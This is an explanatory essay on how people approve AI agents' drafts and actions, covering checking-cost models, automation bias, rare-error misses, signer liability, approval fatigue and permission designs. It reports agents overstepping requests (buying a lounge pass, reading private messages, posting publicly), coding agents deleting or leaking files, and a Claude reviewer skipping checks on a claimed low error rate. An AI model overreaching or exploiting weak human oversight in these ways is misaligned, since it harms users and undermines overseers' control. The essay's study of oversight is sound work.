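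Making errors easier to find improves the result. If software highlighted every difference from the template and cut the time to find an error from 5 minutes to 1, the approver in the example would need 3.4 minutes a draft, and 0.17% of drafts would go out wrong.

Lijo's simplified model assumes that a draft contains at most one error that matters, that nobody raises a false alarm, and that approvers stay equally attentive however long they read. When Lijo varied the assumption about how quickly people find errors, the exact checking times changed, but an approver who trusted the agent too much still never caught more errors than one who knew its true error rate.

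Checking the contract was worthwhile for the purchasing manager's company. If only one contract in 1,000 had a reversed cap that cost $1.95 million, the expected loss would be $1,950 per contract, far more than 24 minutes of the manager's time is worth. But she may not have known the odds, and the company would ordinarily bear the loss rather than her.

### An AI reviewer that did the arithmetic

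Lijo tested part of the model in the earlier experiment, in which a version of Claude checked short financial briefs. Each brief gave three figures for each of three companies, and the reviewer could look up the true figures one at a time. Under its instructions, each lookup took 3 minutes and each missed error wasted ten hours. Checking all nine figures therefore took 27 minutes and saved time on average if more than 4.5% of the briefs (27/600) were wrong.

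When Lijo gave the reviewer the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose, but it rarely followed the formula's gradual steps. At 2%, it checked nothing in three quarters of its reviews. At 5%, it checked every figure in just over half of them, and at 10% and above, it checked every figure in all of them.

When Lijo gave the drafter's error rate as 3% instead of 30%, the reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 briefs. By the time values in its instructions, this saved 21 minutes a brief but lost 135 minutes to missed errors. The reviewer corrected the wrong figure every time it looked up a line that exposed it, and missed errors only when it didn't look. In another 40 reviews, Lijo added an instruction to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. In 26 of them, the reviewer noted that the 3% was unverified but still checked nothing.

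The experiment is a clear case of the first explanation, since the reviewer never stopped paying attention. But the reviewer was not a person. Its instructions included the costs and it did the calculations, while human approvers get tired and rarely have such numbers.

### Do people economise in the same way?

Decent evidence suggests that people also check less when they have less time or when checking takes more effort. Naito cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours for each application after a promotion. They then search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less often valid. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data using suggestions. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, and also when they had a more favourable view of AI. Both results fit Lijo's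 model, which treats a high opinion of the AI as a low estimate of q.

The same reasoning may account for the mixed results of AI explanations, which many designers hope will make an AI easier to check. Research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) found that explanations can make people rely on the AI too much, and that they reduce this over-reliance only when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone.

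Participants' stake in the task also seems to matter. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in their tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The four that found no bias all used experts on tasks like those in their own jobs. This suggests that some of what researchers have called automation bias is a rational choice not to make an effort when little is at stake.

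Programmers report similar habits. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they respond when a coding agent asks for permission. Of the 107 who answered the permission questions, 77% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% at unexpected requests. But only 48% said they read requests carefully, and 21% said they approve them by default.

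These answers are hard to reconcile with the 86% of Anthropic's testers who approved a clearly dangerous command. Recognising such a command takes seconds. If it takes six seconds and missing one wastes ten hours, reading prompts saves time overall when more than about one in 5,900 is dangerous, so a developer should read practically every prompt. The testers had nothing of their own at risk, which may explain much of the difference, and the rest probably comes from people who meant to read attentively but didn't.

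### Looking without seeing

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for evidence against it. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, who attributed the bias to how people divide their attention. People are especially likely to skip an independent check when they have a lot to think about.

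*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms, some of which came with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did better with wrong suggestions, but their share of correct ratings still dropped to 45.5%, compared with 82.3% when the suggestion was right. These radiologists had the evidence in front of them and didn't need to open another file to check it, though deferring to good software can be sensible when an image is unclear.

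Pathologists resisted wrong advice much better in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026). They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. Wrong advice turned a correct judgement into an incorrect one in only 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), by moving the estimate to the wrong side of a 25% threshold. Forming a view before seeing the advice may have protected them, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure. Time pressure seemed to make the errors larger, but it did not make these reversals more frequent, although an increase might be expected if people were saving effort.

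Approvers also pay less attention because of habituation, the tendency to respond less and less to a signal that keeps recurring without consequences. A third of the practitioners Salerno and colleagues surveyed said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and one interviewee described clicking through repeated prompts without looking at them closely.

Habituation is hard to prove from approval records. *Habituation at the Gate* argues that the code reviewers it followed were habituated because they approved more and commented less. According to the paper, reviewers who had simply learned to trust the agents would have approved more but inspected the code as thoroughly as before. Lijo's model contradicts this, since a reviewer who learns that the error rate is lower should spend less time checking. Another result in the paper is better evidence. Among people who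 reviewed several agents, approval rose by similar amounts for three of them (8.7 to 9.8 percentage points). Reviewers who were learning about each agent separately would probably have become more lenient with some than with others. But few people had reviewed more than one agent often enough to compare, and they may have learned, correctly, that agents in general were getting better.

### Rare errors

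In 2005 the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed that people miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. People missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when 1% of the pictures did (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025, *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*). Later experiments have found the effect in radiologists and airport screeners as well as students.

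The tendency to miss rare targets can be much stronger when the targets are very rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a baggage-screening game, who had to look for 78 illegal items, spotted 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An approver is in a similar position if 5% of drafts contain some error but only one in several thousand has a reversed liability cap. She may be alert to wrong prices and still miss the reversed cap.

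Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* to find out what changes when targets become rare. People demanded more evidence before reporting a target, but did not become reliably worse at telling one from other objects. The shift was about as large in professionals as in novices. The published effect may be exaggerated, since smaller studies tended to find larger shifts. It was also stronger when people learned after every picture whether they had been right, and few approvers get that feedback.

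Demanding more evidence for something rare can be rational. A manager who knows that nearly all the drafts she reviews are correct should think an odd-looking clause is more likely to be fine. But if a false alarm would waste two minutes and a missed error would waste ten hours, she should query the clause anyway.

A simpler explanation is boredom. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of 1,420 displays for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked participants whether they had been thinking about something else. People whose minds had wandered missed more Ts, and the group that rarely saw a T had more mind wandering on the displays that contained one. Once the researchers accounted for mind wandering, rarity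 explained little more. This surprised them, and they still think rarity probably has some direct effect.

Adding a second approver helps less than one might hope. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) points out that people who see the same long run of negatives develop the same bias, so their errors don't cancel out. If two approvers each missed 30% of errors independently, only 9% would get past both, but a shared bias would raise that figure. However, Kunar and colleagues list double reading among the measures that have reduced the effect.

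Almost all of this research is about looking at pictures. A contract is different because the approver has to understand a clause before she can see that it is wrong. She is probably no more alert to rare errors in a contract than in a picture, but the percentages may not apply to contracts.

### Errors the approver cannot see

Sometimes the screen doesn't show what the approver needs to know. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents that had damaged, deleted or leaked files, or could have. In 31 of them, the approval prompt was part of the problem because it showed a command but not its effect. For example, a prompt may ask permission to run a setup script that looks routine but could contain any instruction, and the user would have to read the script to find out. In 80 reports, the user had set the agent to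 proceed without asking. Public complaints are not a random sample, so these counts are weak evidence of how common each problem is.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reviews approval designs and finds that users get the most information when they approve a plan or see a file's changes marked up. Most prompts in commercial products instead show a raw command on a single line.

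Omissions are also hard to see, especially in well-written text. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking an AI's assessments of teaching videos caught 51% of planted errors in which the AI reported something that wasn't there, but only 40% of those in which it left out something that was. In Lijo's terms, omissions have a high κ, and if κ is high enough, looking for them isn't worth the time. With an error rate of 5% and ten hours lost to each missed error, the approver shouldn't start looking if finding an omission takes more than about half an hour on average.

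AI developers may also be making the remaining errors harder to find. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), a paper about using AI agents for safety research, argues that when people train an AI by judging its work, the errors that survive will resemble the ones people don't spot. If so, κ rises as q falls. Suppose a new agent reduces the error rate from 5% to 2%, but the remaining errors take 10 minutes to find instead of 5. The break-even rate doubles to 1.7%, and the best checking time falls to under two minutes. If the approver checks for the best time in both cases, the share of drafts that go out with an error also doubles, from 0.85% to 1.7%, even though the new agent makes fewer errors.

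### Which explanation is right?

Both explanations predict that people will miss more errors when errors are rare and after a long run of good drafts, so neither finding favors one explanation over the other. Experiments that change how much a miss matters, while keeping errors equally rare, are more useful. Kunar and colleagues cite research in which people missed fewer rare targets when they earned money for correct answers and lost it for misses. In their own experiments, people with no medical training looked for cancers in mammograms and missed fewer after the researchers stressed the task's medical importance. Signing a pledge to do their best helped people search for letters but made no difference with mammograms, perhaps because people already took looking for cancer seriously.

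The first explanation therefore accounts for part of the problem, but extra motivation doesn't always make people see better. In another of these experiments, the researchers falsely told participants that they were missing about 40% of the cancers when most people missed 20%. The participants became readier to report a cancer but no better at telling one from healthy tissue, so they missed fewer cancers and raised more false alarms.

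It also matters whether the approver ever looked at the error. Lijo's AI reviewer missed only what it hadn't looked up. People also miss many rare targets because they never look at them, but Dewis and colleagues cite eye-tracking research in which people looked directly at a rare target and still rejected it. More time might not have helped them. The evidence on slowing people down is unclear. Kunar and colleagues cite Rich and colleagues, among others, as showing that it does little to reduce the low-prevalence effect, while Caruso and colleagues cite Rich and colleagues for the opposite view, that a forced delay can help.

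An experiment to test whether approvers miss errors in AI drafts through lack of effort or failing attention should tell them the true error rate, vary what they lose by missing an error, place the errors at random points in the session and record which clauses they read. If higher stakes removed most of the misses, and the rest were in clauses nobody had opened, lack of effort would be the main cause. If people still missed errors in clauses they had read, and missed more towards the end of the session, the main cause would be failing attention. None of the experiments on AI drafts described so far does all of this.

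For now, the most likely explanation is that approvers skip most of what they never read to save effort, and miss much of what they do read because their attention fails. The purchasing manager had six minutes for each contract, which took 24 minutes to read, so she may never have reached the clause. The company could have given her more time, the agent's true error rate and a comparison of each contract with the template. Approvers who read everything and still miss errors are more likely to benefit from shorter sessions, fewer requests and making a first judgement before they see the AI's answer.

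The remedies can conflict. If the first explanation is right, the company should tell an approver who overestimates the error rate that only 1% of the drafts are wrong, so that she doesn't waste time. But if the second is right, telling her this could make her less likely to notice the drafts that are wrong.

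## Does personal liability make signers check more carefully?

A company could also try to make approvers check more carefully by penalizing them for the errors they let through. Courts and professional bodies already penalize some signers, including the three lawyers in *Johnson v. Dunn*. The economic argument for penalties is that a signer who skips a clause saves her own time, while other people bear most of the loss if the clause is wrong.

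In the checking model, a missed error wastes someone's time later, and Lijo notes that this person is "often someone else". Suppose again that checking a draft takes 5 minutes, repairing an error takes 10, and 5% of drafts contain one. A missed error wastes 600 minutes in all, but only 100 of them are the signer's. Her break-even error rate is therefore 5/(100 − 10), or 5.6%, which is above the actual 5%, so she saves time by approving every draft unread. Counting everyone's time, the break-even rate is 0.85%, so checking the drafts would save time overall.

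Liability closes this gap by moving more of the cost to the signer. The table shows what the model predicts as her share grows.

| Cost of a missed error to the signer | Her checking time per draft | Drafts that go out with an error | Average cost per draft to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 minutes | None | 5% | 30 minutes |
| 300 minutes | 5.3 minutes | 1.7% | 16 minutes |
| 600 minutes | 8.9 minutes | 0.85% | 14.4 minutes |
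| 6,000 minutes | 20.5 minutes | 0.08% | 21.5 minutes |

Making signers bear half the harm from their mistakes produces most of the benefit of liability. A signer who could lose her career over one mistake checks more than she should, but that is still better overall than not checking at all.

The calculation assumes that she is certain to be penalized for a missed error and that she knows the error rate. If the company traces only one missed error in six back to the person who approved it, the expected penalty falls from 600 minutes to 100, and she is back in the first row. An approver who believes that only 0.5% of drafts are wrong won't start checking until the penalty for a missed error exceeds 1,010 minutes, so making her bear the full 600 minutes won't get her to check.

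### Experiments on accountability

The best-known experiment on whether accountability reduces automation bias is Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick's "Accountability and Automation Bias" (2000). Students performed simulated flight tasks with an automated aid that sometimes missed a problem or gave a wrong instruction. Those held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions were misled by the aid's mistakes less often. Accountability for other things, such as responding quickly, didn't help, which suggests that judging approvers by how fast they empty the queue won't make them check more carefully.

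Professionals may respond less to accountability than students do. In an earlier experiment with airline pilots, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that holding pilots accountable made no significant difference to their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation did double-check more and make fewer errors. But the researchers noticed this only afterwards, and careful pilots may just be more likely to say they feel accountable. Pilots also have their licence and their lives at stake at work, so an experimenter can't make them feel much more accountable.

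How carefully signers check also depends on what they expect to have to explain, and to whom. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded in a 1999 review that people think more critically when they know in advance that they will have to explain how they reached a decision, and that their listener will be well informed and have views they don't know. When they do know what that person wants to hear, they tend to go along with it. An approver who knows the boss wants forty contracts out by five o'clock may therefore sign them without checking carefully.

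Liability can even make people defer more to the software. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, describe the worry that officials will rely too much on an algorithm because they fear punishment for departing from its advice. An approver who follows the company's software can blame it for a mistake, but if she wrongly overrules it, she has to defend her own judgement.

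There is little evidence on whether the 2000 result holds for today's AI. Wilkins, in a thesis on accountability, considers it unclear whether the older research applies to current automation. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) raised the stakes in a task where people received AI advice, and found that pressure could make them better or worse at judging when to follow it. A closer test, the registered experiment *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, is under way and due to run until December 2027. Participants forecast demand for a product, and the researchers separately vary how much they trust the AI and how accountable they are for its errors.

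### Signing in one's own name

Auditing offers evidence from real work. The partner who led an audit of a company's accounts traditionally signed the report in the audit firm's name. From 2009, British law required partners to sign in their own names as well. The law says that signing adds nothing to a partner's civil liability, so the reform tests the effect of attaching a name more than the effect of liability.

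Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, found that British audits improved after the partner in charge was required to sign the audit report. Companies' profits contained fewer unexplained accounting adjustments, which can be a sign of manipulation, and fewer companies just reached an earnings target. Audit fees also rose. Cooley's *PCAOB May Soon Require that Engagement Partners be Named in Audit Report* quotes their reasoning that a more accountable partner may have the team do more work, which would explain both the better audits and the higher fees. But the rule took effect during the financial crisis, when company accounts were changing for many other reasons. Comparing British companies with similar American and European ones reduces this problem, though the crisis affected each country differently.

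The Netherlands introduced a similar requirement before Britain did. In *Audit Quality Effects of an Individual Audit Engagement Partner Signature Mandate*, Blay, Notbohm and colleagues (2014) compared Dutch audits under the rule with earlier Dutch audits and with British ones, and found no substantial change on several measures. Their tests would probably have detected an effect large enough to matter.

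American audit firms have had to name the partner in charge of an audit in a public filing since 2017, although the partner doesn't have to sign personally. *What's in a Name?* (Cunningham, Li and colleagues, 2019) found little sign that audits improved at first. *Impact of the disclosure of audit engagement partners on audit quality*, another American paper, describes earlier findings from other countries as mixed.

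Investors may value the signature even if auditors work no harder. *Does the Requirement of an Engagement Partner Signature Improve Financial Analysts’ Information* (2017) found that more analysts followed British companies after the signature requirement, relative to companies in France, Germany and the Netherlands. This is evidence about how outsiders saw the companies, and only indirectly about the audits.

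Printing the audit partner's name often added little, perhaps because the partner's colleagues, client and regulator already knew who had run the audit. Approval software usually records who approved each contract, so putting the purchasing manager's name on it would probably add little too.

In 2012 Shu, Mazar and colleagues made a more hopeful claim, that people are more honest if they sign a form at the top, before filling it in. Their evidence came partly from 13,488 car insurance policies, where customers who had signed first apparently admitted to driving about 10% more miles, which would raise their premiums. In 2020 the same researchers and two colleagues published six further experiments that found no such effect. Researchers writing on the blog Data Colada then showed that someone had fabricated the insurance data, and the journal retracted the paper in 2021. Even if the result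 had been true, it would have been weak evidence about AI drafts, since it concerned whether drivers honestly reported a mileage they roughly knew, and an approver who hasn't read a contract doesn't know what is in it.

### Penalties for invented citations

Lawyers who file invented citations face penalties, and the number of cases keeps growing. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they cited at least six cases that ChatGPT had made up. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, written in May 2025, Willison (2025) recalls expecting the publicity to deter other lawyers. By then, the French lawyer Damien Charlotin had collected 116 decisions from around the world about material invented by AI. NPR (2025) reported 206 that July. Charlotin's database, also called *AI Hallucination Cases*, listed 1,455 by 17 May 2026, and Vaquill, a company that sells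 legal data, found 2,184 there in October.

Many of these cases don't involve lawyers. By Vaquill's count, people representing themselves account for 885 of the 1,492 American entries and lawyers for 587. The proportion of lawyers may be lower in the United Kingdom. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, classifies 64 of his 100 confirmed or suspected cases as self-represented and 18 as involving lawyers and their teams. People without a law licence aren't subject to professional discipline, so their cases are weak evidence about whether it works. Not every entry records a punishment, either. Vaquill found a professional sanction recorded for only 116 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, and some entries record just a warning.

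Even the lawyers' cases don't show that deterrence has failed. The number of decisions depends on how many filings lawyers draft with AI, what share of those contain false material, and how often a court notices and writes about it. Penalties are meant to reduce the share with false material, but the other two factors have been rising. American entries involving lawyers rose from 207 in 2025 to 361 in 2026 by early October, an annual pace of about 470, or a little over twice the 2025 total. In roughly the same period, the share of American firms with 20 or more lawyers that had fully implemented generative AI rose from 11% to 28%, or about two and a half times. If AI-assisted filings grew at the same rate as adoption and courts noticed the same share of false citations, AI-assisted filings were slightly less likely to contain false citations in 2026 than in 2025.

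That calculation is a rough illustration. The database doesn't record the size of a lawyer's firm, and a firm's "full implementation" may not involve court filings at all. Courts are also probably noticing more false citations now that opponents have tools for checking them, including one that Charlotin built. But he told NPR that he suspected there were many more cases than he had found. Nobody knows how many false citations go unnoticed, so the counts can't show that penalties work either.

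The fines look small. Where Vaquill found a dollar figure for American lawyers, the median was $3,000, including awards of the other side's legal fees. At $300 an hour, that is 600 minutes of a lawyer's time. If courts caught one false filing in six, the expected fine would equal 100 minutes, too little to make checking worthwhile in the earlier example. But fines are not the only consequence. Charlotin told AFP, in *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), that the lawyer's credibility is "in tatters", though some still win the case because they were right about the law. A client's reaction can also matter more than a fine. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama saw little effect from mild sanctions when a client learns what happened and keeps the lawyer anyway.

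A better test would be to run the same citation checker over all the filings in several similar courts, before and after one of them sharply raised its penalties. If false citations then fell faster in that court than in the others, the higher penalties would probably be the reason.

### Blaming someone who could not have caught it

Liability can improve checking only if checking would have found the error. Suppose a clause is so hard to assess without the template that finding an error takes 60 minutes on average. The break-even error rate for everyone together is then 60/590, or about 10%. If 5% of drafts contain errors, even a signer who bears the whole loss should approve them unread, and she loses an average of 30 minutes per approval in penalties. Liability doesn't make her check more, but it makes her cover the company's losses from errors.

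Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist, describes this situation in "Moral Crumple Zones" (2019). Her term refers to a person who, by taking the blame for a failure, protects the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant, where a light showed only that a valve had received the signal to close, not that it had closed. Critics blamed the operators for misunderstanding the control room's displays.

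JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication, applies the idea to a self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver had been streaming a television show. Uber settled with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide, and she later pleaded guilty to a lesser offence. She was partly to blame, since she might well have prevented the death by watching the road. But Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one and left her to monitor a system that rarely required intervention, and people are bad at that kind of monitoring.

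In "The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms" (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight required. The requirement can then do harm, because an agency can defend its use of a flawed algorithm by pointing to the official who approves each decision. Green would require agencies to show that an algorithm is suitable, and that people can oversee it, before they use it. Personal liability could add to the harm, since an agency that can blame an official for each bad decision has less reason to replace the algorithm.

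Green's argument is convincing where reviewers add almost nothing to an automated check, as in the Claude Code experiment. It is weaker where reviewers miss many errors but catch some that nothing else would. A doctor who catches one in three faulty replies is a poor safeguard, but removing her would be worse unless something better replaced her.

Another good reason to keep some responsibility on the signer is that she is often the only person who can refuse. Software engineers can improve the agent and managers can rewrite the policy, but on the afternoon when forty contracts arrive, only the purchasing manager can approve ten and send thirty back. Personal responsibility may help her do that, because a lawyer who tells an impatient partner that she could lose her own licence has a stronger argument than one who just wants more time. But this only works if the signer can refuse without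 losing her job, and the mortgage employees who signed 10,000 affidavits a month probably could not.

It seems fair to hold a signer responsible for approving contracts she never opened, ignoring a specific warning or falsely stating that she had checked. It is much less fair to punish her for missing a clause that most careful readers would also have missed. This resembles negligence law, where liability depends on whether someone failed to take reasonable care as well as on whether harm followed.

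### Signer, company or supplier?

The company controls most of what determines the miss rate, including how many drafts the manager receives and what software she uses to check them. It also knows that more is at stake in a contract for parts that keep its production line running than in one for paper towels. If the company bears the loss, it has a reason to make careful checking possible.

The employer is also far more likely to be able to pay. A purchasing manager doesn't have $1,950,000, and threatening her with a debt she could never repay adds nothing to the threat of losing everything she owns. *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) cites work by Hay and Spier on a similar problem, in which a manufacturer may have to cover the part of the harm that its customers can't afford. An employer is well placed to do the same for its staff.

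The supplier controls the agent's accuracy and much of what customers believe about it. Whether the supplier should be liable for the agent's mistakes depends largely on whether customers can judge that accuracy. In Obidzinski and Oytana's model, a maker chooses how accurate to make an AI and what to charge, and a user decides whether to buy it and how much effort to put into her own judgement. If she judges the accuracy correctly, she should bear all the harm. She will pay less for a tool that exposes her to more liability, so the maker loses money by selling a bad one. If she overrates the AI, she makes too little effort and the maker can exploit her mistake. Moving some of the liability to the maker can then improve the AI's accuracy and, under certain conditions, her effort. The model fits AI drafts imperfectly, because its user puts effort into working out what is at stake in the decision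 rather than into finding errors in the AI's output.

In *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026) model an expert, such as a doctor or lawyer, who can pay to verify an AI's answer, though imperfectly, and can't see how much the developer has invested in accuracy. Making the expert liable encourages her to check but gives the developer no reason to invest. In their model, expert liability is worthwhile only if it gets her to check. Once AI is accurate enough that checking is no longer worth the cost, making the developer liable is better.

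Their model also produces some odd results. An expert who is better at catching errors can lead the developer to build a less accurate AI. Making the developer liable can put a cautious expert off using AI at all, because she expects not to bother checking and a failure would still damage her reputation. They consider a compromise in which the developer pays unless the expert failed to supervise the AI, but a court would then need proof of whether she supervised it. Neither model has been tested against real suppliers' behaviour, and both leave out the employer that stands between the signer and the developer.

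By late 2026 agents are accurate enough that De Chiara and colleagues' argument for developer liability probably applies to many routine drafts. But the supplier doesn't know what a customer will use a draft for. If it had to pay whenever a draft reversed a liability cap, it would have to charge a customer buying paper towels for the risk that another customer's production line stops. It makes more sense for the supplier to pay when it exaggerated the agent's accuracy or knew of a recurring fault and told nobody, since a customer can't easily discover either.

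This means the machinery company bears most of the $1,950,000 from the purchasing manager's contract, having given her four hours to do sixteen hours of reading. The company could try to recover some of it from the software's seller, but business software contracts usually cap the seller's liability, often at about a year's fees.

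## Which decisions should reach a person at all?

The purchasing manager had 240 minutes for forty contracts. Each minute she spent on a contract that matched the template left less time for the one with the reversed liability cap. A needless approval request takes up the reviewer's time and adds to approval fatigue.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this effect with 125 actions that a coding agent might propose. Software scored each action for risk and referred the riskier ones to a simulated reviewer, who caught every dangerous action at first but began to tire after a set number of requests. When the reviewer began to tire after 25 requests, 57% of the dangerous actions got through if the software referred every action, and 42% got through if it referred only the riskiest 64%. The result depends largely on how quickly Turan assumed reviewers tire, and no real people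 took part, so 64% is not a target. But if people tire at anything like that rate, asking a person about every doubtful action can let more dangerous actions through than asking about fewer.

Companies that sell agents hold a similar view. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft told a US government consultation that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers, while Anthropic and Perplexity named approval fatigue as a core weakness. These companies also benefit commercially when their agents interrupt people less.

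*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five commercial agents and found that the agents tend to leave users with either constant requests for permission or an automated reviewer that users can't see into or control. Approving a plan and setting rules in advance fall between these extremes.

### Approving every action or approving a plan

When a person approves every action, the agent shows her each one and waits for her answer before acting. She can stop any mistake before it does harm, and she knows better than any software what she wanted done. But she sees the work one step at a time, and in Anthropic's experiment testers stopped only 13.6% of the dangerous commands.

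With plan approval, the agent proposes a plan, and the person approves or changes it before the agent carries it out. She makes one decision instead of dozens, about the part of the work she is most likely to have an opinion on. That may be why Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single requests.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested plan approval with 248 people and six simulated everyday tasks, such as paying by credit card and booking flights. Some participants could edit the agent's plan, some could correct the agent while it worked, and others could do both or neither. Many participants trusted plans that looked plausible but had flaws. Editing improved one flawed plan but lowered the average quality of each of the three perfect plans from 5 out of 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8.

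A good plan also doesn't guarantee a good result. In one travel task the plan was correct, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. The agent succeeded 6% of the time when participants could neither edit the plan nor correct the agent as it worked, and 23% of the time when they could correct the agent. Agents have improved greatly since early 2025, so these rates are out of date, but an approver still can't tell from a plan to "choose a suitable flight" which flight the agent will choose.

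The agent can also stop for approval at a few points during a task. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) built a model that places these stops where they save the most time, and tested it with 48 people. Compared with checking only at the end, the stops cut average task time by 13.5%, and 81% of participants preferred them.

A simplified calculation, cruder than theirs, gives an idea of how far apart the stops should be. Suppose a check takes a minutes, each of the agent's steps takes t minutes, and each step goes wrong with probability p. Checking every n steps costs a/n minutes per step, and an error wastes about n/2 steps of work before anyone finds it. The total is lowest when

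n = √(2a / pt).

If the error rate falls from 4% to 1%, the agent can work twice as long between checks. But the formula accounts only for wasted time, so a step that nobody can undo, such as sending a signed contract, needs a check immediately beforehand, whatever interval the formula gives.

### Rules set in advance

A standing rule sets whether all actions of a given kind are allowed, blocked or referred to a person. The machinery company could have let its agent send any contract that differed from the template only in names, quantities and prices within set limits, and referred the rest to the purchasing manager. The contract with the reversed cap would then have reached her, perhaps with two or three others, and she would have had an hour for each.

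Yan compared standing rules with approval of every action and with automated review. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an AI assistant through the same simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were needed to do what the user had asked. The other seven were overreach: actions beyond the request, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, reading private messages or posting publicly that the user was travelling.

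One group decided on every action. A second group decided on ten actions, after an AI model had let the other eight through. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" as the rule for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| | Approving every action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
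| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreach approved when the participant was asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of every action and 14.5 points less than automated review. Only the larger difference remained reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. More than half of the rules group joined later, without random assignment. Among the originally randomized participants, though, the gaps were wider, at 25 and 19 points. Nearly all the necessary actions went ahead in every group.

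Few overreach actions went ahead automatically, because most rules left the decision to the participant. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants personally approved 133, and the other 15 went ahead automatically under an "allow" rule.

It is unclear why they approved so much. Anyone who had chosen "never" received no requests of that kind, so the people who did receive them may already have been more permissive. That can't be the whole explanation, because even when the total includes actions blocked by "never" rules, 60% of overreach went ahead in the rules group, compared with 40% in the group that decided on every action. Perhaps choosing "ask" felt like a precaution in itself, and participants relaxed afterwards.

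The automated review group's results fit poorly with the argument from scarcity. The AI model referred all seven overreach actions to the participants, along with only three necessary ones. These participants had eight fewer requests than the people who decided on everything, yet they refused no more of the overreach. Two minutes of decisions is probably too short for anyone to tire, so the experiment doesn't refute the argument, but it does suggest that cutting the number of requests isn't enough. If the software had blocked all ten actions, it would have stopped all the overreach, but also three actions the user wanted.

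"Never" is hard to choose for a broad category. A rule against spending money would have blocked the lounge pass, but also the airport ride the user had asked for. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that offers narrower rules. When an agent wants to email a report, for example, the user can allow attachments from one folder to one recipient, and the tool asks again only if the agent goes outside those limits. In 50 real sessions, the tool detected 278 of the 291 actions that went outside the limits. In a study of 16 people, participants chose these narrow permanent permissions 3.5 times as often as an ordinary "always allow" for a whole tool. People may therefore be more willing to settle a decision in advance if the rule is specific enough.

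Existing rules are often very broad. Anthropic found that by June 2026 nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands. It found that 5% allowed every command and another 43% let the agent run any program in a language such as Python, which in practice allows almost as much.

Yan suggests that software could detect repeated approvals and propose a narrower rule for the user to confirm. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may only reflect fatigue. If the purchasing manager approved forty contracts without reading them, software that treated those approvals as a preference would send the next contract without asking for approval.

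### Software that refers only risky cases

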